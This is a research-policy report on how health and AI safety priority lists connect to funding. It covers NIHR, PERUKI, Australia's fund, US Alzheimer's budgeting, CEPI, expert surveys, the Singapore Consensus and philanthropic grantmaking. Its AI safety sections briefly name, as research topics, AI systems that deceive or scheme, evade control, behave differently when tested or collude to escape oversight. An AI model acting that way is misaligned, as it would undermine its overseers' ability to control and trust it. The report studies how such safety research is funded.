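Ordinary commissioning, with a brief for each question, ties money to a priority list more tightly than the rolling call does. Hammond and Hay (2025), in *Quality and costs of commissioned vs. researcher-led NIHR research*, compared 82 randomised trials that ended in 2017 or 2018 to test whether commissioned trials turn out worse. They had predicted that the researcher-led trials would be of higher quality and better value.

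| Measure | Commissioned | Researcher-led |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 52 |
| Trials with main results in an outside journal | 29 | 49 |
| Mean impact factor of the journal | 40.8 | 111.2 |
| Mean relative citation ratio | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| Mean award | £1.43 million | £1.35 million |
| Mean cost per participant | £11,271 | £4,425 |

A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent papers receive. Very few journals have one above 100, so the gap mostly reflects how many trials were published in a handful of famous journals. Publication there is a poor measure of whether a trial helped patients, as Hammond and Hay partly concede. Editors like surprising results on common diseases, while a funder may commission a trial because a dull question has gone unanswered for years.

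The relative citation ratio is fairer because it compares a paper with others in the same field. By this measure, the commissioned trials received more than four times as many citations as similar papers, though their difference from the researcher-led trials fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The commissioned trials were also at least as likely to be published as the researcher-led ones.

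Neither commissioned nor researcher-led trials were clearly cheaper. Their average awards were close, and the cost per participant in commissioned trials was so uncertain (95% interval £1,417 to £21,124) that a few small, expensive trials could explain the gap. An earlier conference abstract, *Commissioned vs. researcher-led research*, covered 108 NIHR trials and found the opposite pattern in total cost, with commissioned trials receiving £671,427 on average and researcher-led trials £883,295.

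The two groups also had different mixes of programmes. Ten of the researcher-led trials, but only one commissioned trial, belonged to the programme that studies how treatments work. Commissioned questions come from many sources, so the comparison can't show how trials of JLA priorities in particular turn out.

Hammond and Hay offer three possible reasons for the difference: commissioned questions may be harder, briefs may be flawed, and teams may care less about a question they didn't choose. If the questions are harder, lower citations could just be a consequence of doing research that nobody would otherwise do. Flawed briefs are more worrying because the NIHR advises applicants to stick closely to the brief, which gives researchers who notice that the question is wrong or the trial unworkable a reason not to say so until they have the funding. The JLA priority with the badly worded call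 went unfunded, but at least no one had spent money on a trial.

### A network that works through its own list

Paediatric Emergency Research in the UK and Ireland (PERUKI) is a network of emergency departments that run studies together. It doesn't have a large research budget, but it controls access to hospitals where trials can run, which is almost as scarce as funding. A trial of emergency treatment for children usually needs many hospitals, and in 2015 the network had 43.

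In *Establishing the Research Priorities of Paediatric Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, Hartshorn, O'Sullivan and colleagues describe how the network chose its priorities soon after it formed. Forty-six members submitted 249 questions. The executive committee cut these to 60, keeping only unanswered questions that several emergency departments could study together, and 58 members then rated them. Because its capacity was limited, the network planned to help studies on the leading questions first, with their protocols, grant applications and recruitment.

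PERUKI's priority list was strongly tied to the research that followed, because the people who wrote it would also do the research and had removed the questions they couldn't study. By the network's own account, this worked. Sloane (2024) says the list drove the network's research for a decade, and that PERUKI was involved in winning more than £15 million in grants. Sloane, Waterfield and colleagues (2026), in *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, report that multi-centre studies have addressed most of the original priorities.

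They don't give a count by question, though, and it isn't clear whether "most" refers to the 60 rated questions or the 20 that the network published as its priorities. One study they name, on children with petechiae (small spots under the skin that can indicate a serious infection), fits two of the top 20 questions. Another, a trial of two drugs for prolonged seizures, fits none of them, though it may fit one of the other 40. The third-ranked question, on how much fluid to give children in septic shock, led to a pilot trial, which can address the question without answering it.

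Some of the questions were also much cheaper to answer than others. Three of the top 20 were about how departments currently handle sedation and pain relief and which safety problems are most common, which a network can find out by surveying its own members.

When the network refreshed its list with the JLA method, the organisers put unanswered questions from 2015 back into the process. The top question is now how to identify children at risk of serious infection. In 2015 it was whether any blood markers could predict serious bacterial illness. Major injuries and asthma also appear near the top of both lists. This overlap suggests that a decade of organised work left some of the most important problems open, although the newer questions are broader, so good studies could have settled parts of them.

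Other items are new, such as overcrowding, mental health and care for children with special educational needs. The original exercise surveyed only the network's members, whereas this one gave parents an equal say. A network can therefore follow its own list faithfully and still neglect things that matter to families. Sloane and colleagues acknowledge that merging questions made them less specific, which may make the new list harder to work through than the old one.

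Nobody knows how much of the £15 million would have been awarded without the list. Emergency doctors who wanted to study septic shock might have applied for grants anyway, but applying would probably have been harder without the network's 43 hospitals ready to recruit patients. The network and the list started together, and the network may have contributed more to the funding than the list did.

### Australia's Medical Research Future Fund

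Australian law links health research funding to a priority list. The Medical Research Future Fund is a A$20 billion endowment whose investment returns pay for health research. According to the Australian Medical Research Advisory Board's *Australian Medical Research and Innovation Priorities 2024-2026* (2024), the board sets a strategy every five years and a list of priorities every two. Under the *Medical Research Future Fund Act 2015*, the health minister "must take into account" the current priorities when deciding what to fund.

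The same section allows the minister to consider any other relevant matter, so the minister must consider the list but can fund something else. The minister must also report to Parliament on the grants. The act also required a review of the fund, which ministers agreed to complete by the end of 2024, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Statutory Review of the Medical Research Future Fund Act 2015* (2025).

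The national auditor, ANAO, checked how this had worked up to 2021, when the fund had awarded 670 grants worth A$1.8 billion. It judged the health department's management largely effective and the grants largely consistent with the law. But it found no evidence of how the priorities had influenced the fund's ten-year plan, which divides A$5.1 billion among 20 initiatives, and it found that the department hadn't consistently told the minister which priorities a proposed call for applications would address.

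The second finding seems more serious, because a minister can hardly weigh a list properly if the briefing doesn't connect it to the decision. Yet the department was still judged largely compliant overall. A legal duty to consider something is easy to meet on paper and hard for outsiders to check. The auditor could check here only because it had access to the department's files.

The ten-year plan also covers a much longer period than the two-year list. It runs from 2018–19 to 2027–28, during which the board would set priorities about five times. Most of those lists could affect how the department spends money within an initiative, but not how the plan originally divided it. The advisory board was also in a weak position because, when the auditor reported, it had been without any members appointed by the minister since March 2021.

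The list for 2020 to 2022 had 12 priorities, including primary care research, public health interventions, digital health, and ageing and aged care. Most proposals to a medical research fund would fit at least one of them, so a minister would find it hard to depart from the list.

The minister reported to Parliament on the grants awarded under the first two sets of priorities. But the auditor concluded that the department lacked adequate measures of the fund's performance, and recommended that it develop them. The department agreed. Most of the activities in its evaluation strategy, published in November 2020, had not yet taken place.

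### Alzheimer's research in the United States

The US Congress has tied a priority list to the budget process. Under the Alzheimer's Accountability Act, passed in December 2014 as part of a larger spending law, the NIH must estimate each year how much money Alzheimer's research needs and send the estimate to the president, who passes it to Congress. Other officials can comment on the figure but can't change it. People call this a bypass budget because it avoids the usual process, in which the health department and the White House trim the NIH's requests. Cancer and HIV research already had similar arrangements.

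The estimate draws on a public list of research milestones. Scientists and others recommend research at a series of summits. The National Institute on Aging, the part of the NIH that leads on Alzheimer's, turns these recommendations into milestones with criteria for success. It publishes progress on each milestone, so outsiders can see which ones are late, which they couldn't do with a priority like "ageing and aged care".

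Congress doesn't have to provide what the NIH asks for, but it has been generous. NIH spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from about $0.6 billion in 2015 to more than $3 billion a year in the early 2020s. That is a much bigger change than any in the autism, newborn or comparative effectiveness figures.

But the bypass budget probably wasn't the main cause. Congress agreed to add about $350 million for 2016, while the first estimate under the act covered 2017. The NIH had already published that estimate, so legislators could have read it before they voted, but they were clearly willing to spend more. Patient groups had campaigned for the act and the money, and the same political support could explain both. The bypass budget may have helped by giving sympathetic legislators a specific figure to vote for.

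### Epidemic diseases and CEPI

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013 killed more than 11,000 people before any vaccine was licensed. In December 2015 WHO published a list of diseases that could cause the next emergency and lacked adequate vaccines and treatments. The 2018 version had eight entries, including Lassa fever, Nipah virus, and the coronavirus diseases MERS and SARS. The last, "Disease X", stood for a disease scientists didn't yet know about.

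WHO had little money of its own to spend on vaccines. In 2017 several governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to pay for vaccines that companies had little commercial reason to develop. Its first call for proposals covered MERS, Lassa and Nipah, all from WHO's priority list.

CEPI uses WHO's list but isn't bound by it. In 2019 it began funding vaccines against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that WHO had considered for the 2018 list but left off. CEPI's early portfolio also omitted Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, which had been on the list from the start. A vaccine funder has to consider whether a vaccine is feasible and who would buy it, so these departures may be sensible. But WHO can't require CEPI to justify them, and no other funder automatically takes on the diseases CEPI passes over.

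### How the ties compare

| Arrangement | Who owns the list | Is money reserved? | Must the funder answer for departures? | Is progress published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIHR rolling call | JLA partnerships | No sum stated | No | No award total in the call documents |
| Marie Curie scheme | A partnership the charity led | £500,000 for one theme | No | Too early to tell |
| PERUKI | The network | No, but it offers support and access to hospitals | Only informally, to members | Its own summary, with no count by question |
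| Medical Research Future Fund | An official advisory board | For medical research, but not for each priority | The minister must consider the list and report on grants | Yes, but with inadequate performance measures in 2021 |
| US Alzheimer's research | NIH, with outside experts | Congress decides each year | Congress can ignore the estimate | Yes, by milestone |
| WHO list and CEPI | WHO | CEPI's budget is for epidemic vaccines | Not to WHO | CEPI reports on what it funds, not on the whole list |

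No arrangement is strong in every column. Legal force seems to matter less than one might expect. The Australian audit found no sign that the priorities had shaped the largest spending plan. PERUKI has no legal duty, yet its list seems to have guided its work more directly.

In both the PERUKI and Marie Curie cases, the organisation behind the list also controls something researchers need. The MS Society and the WHO newborn group were in a similar position. This makes it easier to act on the list, but it also affects what goes on it, since organisations tend to prefer questions they can handle, a preference that PERUKI made an explicit rule.

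Publishing progress is more important when one organisation holds the priority list and another holds the money. For example, the NIHR could cheaply publish a table of JLA awards that names the question each one addresses. But publication only helps if the priorities are specific enough for someone to notice that nothing has happened. The Alzheimer's milestones are better in this respect than Australia's priorities.

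### Separating the list from the money

The three largest arrangements all came with new money, so their priority lists may have influenced funding less than it appears. Payments from Australia's fund rose from A$18 million in 2016–17 to A$598 million in 2020–21.

One way to separate the effect of the list from the effect of a larger budget is to calculate what the listed questions would have received if their share had stayed the same. Suppose a funder's budget grows from £100 million to £300 million, and the share going to listed questions rises from 20% to 25%. Those questions would receive £75 million, compared with £60 million at the old share.

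funding for listed questions: £20 million → £75 million, an increase of £55 million

increase if the share had stayed at 20%: (0.20 × £300 million) − £20 million = £40 million

remaining increase: £55 million − £40 million = £15 million

If the list did not help to increase the budget, it accounts for at most the £15 million. Even that is uncertain, because other things may also have changed the share, as the autism figures showed. If the list helped to persuade politicians to provide the new money, it also accounts for some of the £40 million. This is plausible for Alzheimer's research, where the estimate goes to Congress, but less so for Australia, where the act created the fund before the advisory board had set any priorities.

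Australia's two-year cycle could provide a better test. When the board replaces one priority with another, evaluators could check whether the share of new calls falls for the old priority and rises for the new one. The size of the budget would affect both topics equally. The priorities would have to be narrow enough for evaluators to sort calls reliably. Evaluators would also need to allow for delay, since the department may have planned a call long before the list changed.

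For CEPI, the comparison would be between diseases on WHO's list and similar ones that narrowly missed it. Chikungunya suggests that a disease can miss the list and still be funded, but one disease can't show how much difference being listed makes. There are also far too few epidemic diseases for the statistical comparison that might work with JLA questions.

### What a tighter tie costs

Funders that reserve money for a narrow question may have very few applications to choose from. Suppose application quality follows a normal distribution, and applicants to narrow calls are as able as other applicants. If a funder backs the best ten of 100 applications to an open call, those projects will average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If it backs the best of three applications to a narrow call, that project will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, or about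 1.5 if there are ten applications.

The gap could be larger in practice, because a neglected question may have few trained researchers. The narrow call may still be justified, since a decent study of a question nobody else would fund can be worth more than an excellent study that another funder would have supported. But the funder should be willing to reject every application, which is harder when it has promised to spend a fixed sum by a fixed date.

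The NIHR's rolling call avoids most of this problem by accepting applications on any JLA priority at repeated deadlines, so a team can take time to form and apply when it's ready. However, popular questions may attract most of the applications and unpopular ones none, as already happens without the call.

Tying money more closely to a priority list also leaves less room for ideas that nobody foresaw when the list was written. The risk is greater with ten-year plans, although Australia's fund could still react to COVID-19. By June 2021 it had made 53 grants worth A$69 million as part of the government's response, just under 4% of the total value of its grants.

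WHO's list allowed for unknown diseases by including Disease X as a placeholder. Preparing for a known disease also helped with an unknown one. CEPI had been funding a MERS vaccine at the University of Oxford, whose researchers used the same modified virus as the basis for their COVID-19 vaccine. This worked partly because related viruses cause MERS and COVID-19, and a placeholder would have been less help with a disease unlike anything on the list.

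Another solution is to keep revising the priorities while the money is being spent. *On-going collaborative priority-setting for research activity* (2015) describes a partnership in the north of England, mainly of universities and health service organisations, that had £20 million over five years. Half came from the NIHR and half from the partners, partly as staff time. Because the funding didn't lock in every project at the start, researchers and health service managers could keep changing their plans. For instance, when the rules for buying health services changed, one team replaced a planned programme with a shorter course.

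The partnership's internal evaluation found that this took more time than ordinary project planning, and that projects could drift as the partners' needs changed. Some managers struggled to free up the staff time they had promised. The first priorities were also set less collaboratively than the later ones. The partners had about eight weeks to prepare their bid, and one project leader recalled writing it "in great haste" from personal experience of running services.

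## AI safety priority lists and what followed them

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals that nobody gave them. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to behave as intended and monitoring them in use.

AI safety researchers have been writing priority lists for over a decade. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter and a set of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The priorities were unranked and ranged from the legal status of self-driving cars to controlling very advanced systems. Within days Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the institute for research, and by July it had chosen 37 projects to share about $7 million.

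As with the MS Society, the organisation that produced the list also awarded the grants. Few other funders supported such work in 2015, so much of the research probably wouldn't have happened without the grants. It is less clear that the research depended on the list, because Musk was already worried about AI and the priorities were broad enough to fit almost any sensible choice of 37 projects.

The lists from 2025 and 2026 came out of larger consultations, but none appears to have had money promised to it beforehand.

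### A ranking from 53 experts

The most explicit ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Most of those invited had written papers that the survey used as examples of the areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 researchers replied. About half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits.

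Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on two statements. One, for importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of economic damage. The other, for tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These five areas came top (the number of raters is in brackets):

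| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
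| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The order means very little with so few raters. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third place. A 3 from that person would have dropped it to sixth.

Even first and fifteenth place are hard to tell apart. Suppose that individual ratings of an area have a standard deviation of 0.8, and that four people rate it on each statement. With averages of about 4.5 for importance and 4.2 for tractability:

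standard error of each average = 0.8 ÷ √4 = 0.4

standard error of the promise score ≈ √((4.2 × 0.4)² + (4.5 × 0.4)²) ≈ 2.5

standard error of the gap between two areas ≈ 2.5 × √2 ≈ 3.5

The fifteenth area scored 17.00, which was 4.25 below the first, not much more than one standard error. The spread of 0.8 is an assumption, but it would have to be far smaller for the exact ranks to be reliable. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional. They left out 29 areas that had too few ratings.

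Different people rated different areas in the survey, so a few generous specialists could lift their own field above the others. In a CHNRI exercise, every expert sees the whole list, so a generous scorer tends to raise all the ideas together. All but one of the survey's 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This finding is hopeful, but it is less informative because respondents were mostly rating the kind of work they had chosen to do.

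The ranking's general pattern is more believable than its exact order. Nine of the top 15 areas were about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while theoretical work on how neural networks learn came near the bottom. The time limit partly explains this, since a new test is easier to finish in two years than a new theory. Several security problems scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controlling access to models, for example, got 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues advise governments to consider these security problems, because they may need more money and time than a small grant provides.

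Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) announces a paper that the security company wrote with RAND, a research organisation, and others. The paper draws on more than 20 experts from AI companies, industry, government and universities, and lists the top ten priorities for importance and the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, assessment protocols and ways of responding to incidents. The most important tend to need partnerships with government or deep technical research, for example on confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. Similarly, the IAPS respondents rated confidential computing much higher for importance than for tractability.

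The two separate rankings are useful because a small charity and a government department should probably start from different ends of the list. But Irregular says no single organisation can take on all of the most important priorities, and it doesn't assign them to anyone in its announcement.

### Agreement without a ranking

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) involved more people but made fewer choices. A planning committee of eight, including Russell, Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it from the International AI Safety Report and more than ten existing research agendas. Over 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the draft at a meeting on 26 April 2025, and the organisers revised it in response to their comments.

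The result sorts technical research into three broad areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it doesn't try to rank research directions. The lack of ranking probably made agreement easier, particularly among competing companies and countries. But it also means that funders can't use the result to decide what not to fund, and that almost any technical safety project would count as uptake.

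Singapore hosted a second meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth area, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse. It also picks out three groups of priorities as critical because of the past year's events:

- preventing and withstanding misuse, such as cyberattacks and fake sexual images
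- making models safer when anyone can download and modify them
- finding ways to test and control systems that resist oversight, including systems that behave differently when they detect a test

This is more selective than the 2025 version, although the three groups are still broad and are not ranked against each other. A separate guide for policymakers lists urgent research for seven policy areas, from biological weapons to mental health. For child safety, it describes the science as comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that are hard to remove. Counting research grants would be a poor way to measure progress on a priority like that.

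At the 2026 meeting, the organisers revisited their list after a year, which few health exercises do, but they updated it to reflect changes in AI. The executive summary describes new capabilities and incidents and does not report how much research or money each of the 2025 priorities had attracted.

Neither meeting tied a budget to its list. The organisers hope the 2026 version will "inform research funding", and some participants were funders or worked for them. Staff from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the UK AI Security Institute took part in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, contributed in 2026. Experience with the JLA suggests inviting funders doesn't by itself get priorities adopted.

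### Looking for grants that followed

A limited search found no call for proposals, grant or programme that credits the IAPS survey or either Singapore list for its choice of topics. A funder could have used one of them without saying so, and the 2026 lists are too recent to judge. But funders in this field explain their reasoning at length, so the lack of any acknowledgement is notable.

The clearest use of the survey was by its own publisher, IAPS, which cited it when recommending goals for the US government's 2025 plan for AI research and development. This was an attempt to influence federal funding, but the citation doesn't show whether it worked.

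*Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by two officials from the Singapore agency that helped organise the meeting, describes what they wanted to happen after the first Consensus. They call the Consensus a living document, ask for feedback and encourage technical collaboration. They offer it to governments as a shared research roadmap, but the article doesn't announce any funding for the priorities.

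Singapore does fund research that matches the list, but one grant call shows why matching topics are poor evidence of influence. AI Singapore, a national research programme, announced its *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) on 15 April 2025, 11 days before the meeting. The call offered up to S$1.2 million per project and had a theme on controlling AI agents, with "alignment and safety" as a sub-theme. Projects were due to start in January 2026, and an evaluator who saw that date might mistake them for a response to the Consensus.

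The government has since promised more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030. According to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026), the funding's priorities include responsible AI and systems that use fewer resources. These categories are too broad to trace to any particular list.

Research on groups of interacting AI agents looks more like a case where priority-setting influenced funding. Three of the survey's top 11 areas concerned such groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) describes a joint call, a year later, that offered $10 million for this subject in grants of up to $1 million. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and Google.org are partners in the call. The first three also had staff at the 2025 Singapore meeting.

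However, the survey and the call both cite Hammond and colleagues (2025). O'Brien and colleagues treat that work as a sign of growing concern about multi-agent risks, while the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* uses it to argue that making individual models safe isn't enough. The foundation also places its call in a line of research going back to the 1980s. The experts and the funders could easily have reached the same view from the same papers, in which case the call would count as uptake but not as an additional effect of the survey.

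Large grants to existing organisations raise the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues name Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, as an example of work on their top-ranked area. They mention Redwood Research in connection with their fourth-ranked area. Redwood develops ways to control AI systems that may be trying to evade control. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood.

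That is almost $140 million for two organisations that match the survey's leading priorities, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the funder was already supporting both before the survey came out. A simple count could therefore exaggerate the survey's success. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) attributes the larger grants to faster AI progress, confidence in strong teams and the prospect of new donors. It doesn't mention the survey or the Singapore lists.

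### Topics chosen by the funders' own staff

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas through its main call for technical safety research, *Request for Proposals* (2025). More was available if the applications were good enough. Staff drew up the list of areas in consultation with technical advisers. The staff warned that it was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and wasn't meant to name the most important research in the field.

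The staff also marked eight areas as favourites, including tests of whether AI systems could work together to escape human oversight. They set a high bar for three others, including completely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Applicants could propose work outside the 21 areas, but proposals within them had priority.

This list probably had more influence on applicants than any of the expert consultations, because the people who wrote it also decided which applications to fund. It can't have been a response to the consultations, since applications closed on 15 April 2025, before the first Singapore meeting and before IAPS published its survey. An evaluator who credited the survey for grants from this call that match its priorities would have the order of events backwards.

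The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, chose topics for its Alignment Project in a similar way. The project, launched in July 2025, is an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended and on controlling them if they don't. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the team explains that it deliberately focused on areas it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". The list covers some topics in much more detail than others, mainly because the institute's own researchers and their collaborators had worked on them. The team also referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and welcomed proposals on topics that weren't on its own list.

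A funder looking for underrated topics has little reason to follow a survey of the community that underrates them, and might even favour the areas ranked lowest. Research on optimisation, the process by which a model learns from its training data, was among the lowest-rated areas in the IAPS survey. Yet one of the three projects UK AISI singled out when it announced its first grants was about designing an optimiser whose results are easier to predict. The rating and the grant could both be reasonable, because the survey was about measurable progress within two years and the fund can support work that takes longer.

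The Alignment Project came after both 2025 lists, so they could have influenced it. But UK AISI also influenced the first Singapore Consensus, which the planning committee drafted from documents that included research agendas from UK AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When the institute later funds something in the Consensus, it may be following its own earlier views.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team, then shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Being on an outside priority list wasn't a criterion. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, who had helped to plan the Singapore Consensus. As with the WHO newborn list, some of the people who write the priorities also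 do the research, so it is unsurprising that the two match.

When the grants were announced in February 2026, the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), also promised a second round, which UK AISI expected to open that summer. UK AISI now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Anyone planning to use the second round to fund projects from a priority list would have to find another funder.

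Coefficient Giving has meanwhile moved towards making larger grants and faster decisions. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. That grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's whole fund. It approved another grant, of $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

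A JLA partnership takes 12 to 18 months, which is too long to fit inside such a process. The grantmakers could still consult an existing list, and a few well-informed people may produce better choices than a survey with three or four raters per area. But the grantmakers' reasons are harder for outsiders to examine than a published ranking, and any blind spots they share will affect a large part of the field's funding.

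### What the funding totals leave out

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) brings together estimates of what the main philanthropic funders give. The largest entries, along with some smaller ones, are:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
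| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

These rows add up to about $540 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals may count some money twice, because funders give to one another's programmes. Several of the 2026 figures are rough guesses. The Longview figure doubles Longview's growth in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation figure is based on the $130 million it has given so far and its plan to spend $1 billion across all its causes.

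This growth makes the 2025 lists harder to judge. On these figures, a topic that kept the same share of the money would receive more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Almost every topic will therefore seem to have gained funding, whether or not it was on the lists.

Definitions affect the totals nearly as much as growth does. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only about $12 million from the same funder that year, because it included only technical projects on alignment and oversight. For 2025, Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for its wider portfolio, while MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical safety team's grants at over $150 million. An evaluator who compared Transformer's 2024 figure with Coefficient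 Giving's 2025 figure would calculate 29-fold growth, although funding roughly doubled by Coefficient Giving's own figures.

None of these totals is broken down by research area. The bulletin lists funders but not topics, and the Singapore categories are too broad to sort grants usefully. The IAPS survey's 105 areas would be more suitable, but someone would have to code the grants by area before making a comparison like those in health research.

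The largest gap is spending inside AI companies. The bulletin has no row for it or for government spending. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others employ many safety researchers and give them computing power that few universities could afford, but they don't publish itemised accounts of what this costs. The OpenAI Foundation's grants are separate from what the company spends on its own research.

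Leaving companies out could make the field's spending look much closer to a priority list than it is, or much further from it. As an invented example, suppose outside funders spend $500 million, with 40% going to listed priorities, and companies spend $1 billion, with 10% going to them. The share spent on listed priorities would be 40% without companies and 20% with them.

share visible in public grants: $200 million ÷ $500 million = 40%

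share of all spending: ($200 million + $100 million) ÷ $1.5 billion = 20%

If the companies put 70% into listed priorities instead, the true share would be 60%, but the grant records would look the same.

Companies would also have to decide what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell, so a company could reasonably assign the cost to safety, to product development or partly to each. Two companies doing identical work could therefore report very different safety budgets.

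A breakdown by topic would help outside funders even if the totals were imprecise. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers may have a reason to understate what their models can do when regulations depend on it, and so may underinvest in ways to detect hidden abilities. Detecting hidden abilities ranked sixth in the survey and had more raters than any other area. Some companies, including Anthropic, work on it, but without figures a charity can't tell whether its grant would fill a gap or duplicate research a company already funds.

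## Follow-through steps for an AI safety priority exercise

Nobody has tested a follow-through plan for an AI safety priority list. The health evidence suggests seven steps, though it supports some of them much better than others. Months are counted from the day the list is published.

| Step | When | Health finding behind it | Strength of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funder reserves money or promises a written response | Before the exercise | Lists went furthest when the organisation behind them also controlled money or access to hospitals | Moderate: several cases agree, but without comparison groups |
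| One organisation agrees to own the list | Before the exercise | The eczema list had a charity to promote it; the cellulitis list had none and lost momentum | Weak: one person described both |
| Each funder says what it would pay for | During the exercise | Funders at WHO's 2009 meeting often disagreed with researchers | Very weak: nobody compared their answers with their later grants |
| The people who ranked an item help to narrow it | Months 0 to 2 | One funder wrote a call that nobody could answer; parents improved a different project | Weak: the cases are clear but few |
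| Funders issue a call with money attached | Months 2 to 6 | Scientists needed much more NIH money to leave familiar topics | Fairly strong on money, but not about lists |
| Someone builds capacity where applicants are few | From month 4 | Some calls on JLA priorities drew few or weak applications | Weak: interviews only |
| The owner publishes grants by item | Every year | Few health exercises can say what happened to their priorities | Strong that records are missing; nobody has tested whether publishing them changes funding |

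Most of these steps are cheap compared with the research itself, so they may be worth trying even on weak evidence. Organisers should design the evaluation at the same time as the exercise, because the evidence is too weak to assume the steps work.

The survey item "Multi-agent metrics and evaluations", meaning ways to measure how groups of AI agents behave, can show what the steps involve. It came seventh in the IAPS survey. According to O'Brien and colleagues, seven people rated it, giving it 4.43 for importance and 4.14 for tractability, and its promise score was 18.35. Multi-agent security came eighth with 18.29, a meaningless difference. The item is a useful test because the joint call on multi-agent safety already offers up to $10 million for the wider subject. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the call in June. Organisers can copy the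 call's terms, but they also have to work out what it leaves unfunded.

### Before the exercise

AI safety has few large funders, which makes it easier to get commitments. The 1 November edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy will give about $1.45 billion in 2026. That is 78% of the roughly $1.85 billion forecast for all the funders in its table, though some money may be counted twice. Commitments from these three funders could therefore cover most of the outside money.

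Each letter should either state a sum for listed items or give a date by which the funder will answer yes or no to every item, with a reason. If the reason for a no is that another funder is better placed, the answer is useful if it names that funder. One funder told Staley and colleagues that the question is sometimes who is best placed to pay for the research, and that the answer is often somebody else. Funders should answer item by item because the Australian audit showed how easily a general duty to consider priorities can leave no trace.

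The Bulletin forecasts that Coefficient Giving will give more in 2026 than all the other funders in its table combined. This concentration makes a refusal from Coefficient Giving more serious, so organisers should try to get at least one smaller funder to commit as well.

A call for proposals also won't reach all of this money. The Bulletin reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research, and that the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. With these funders, follow-through means bringing a particular grantmaker a costed project and a team to do it. Coefficient Giving also runs Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start new safety organisations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. An item that needs a permanent organisation might do better there than in a call.

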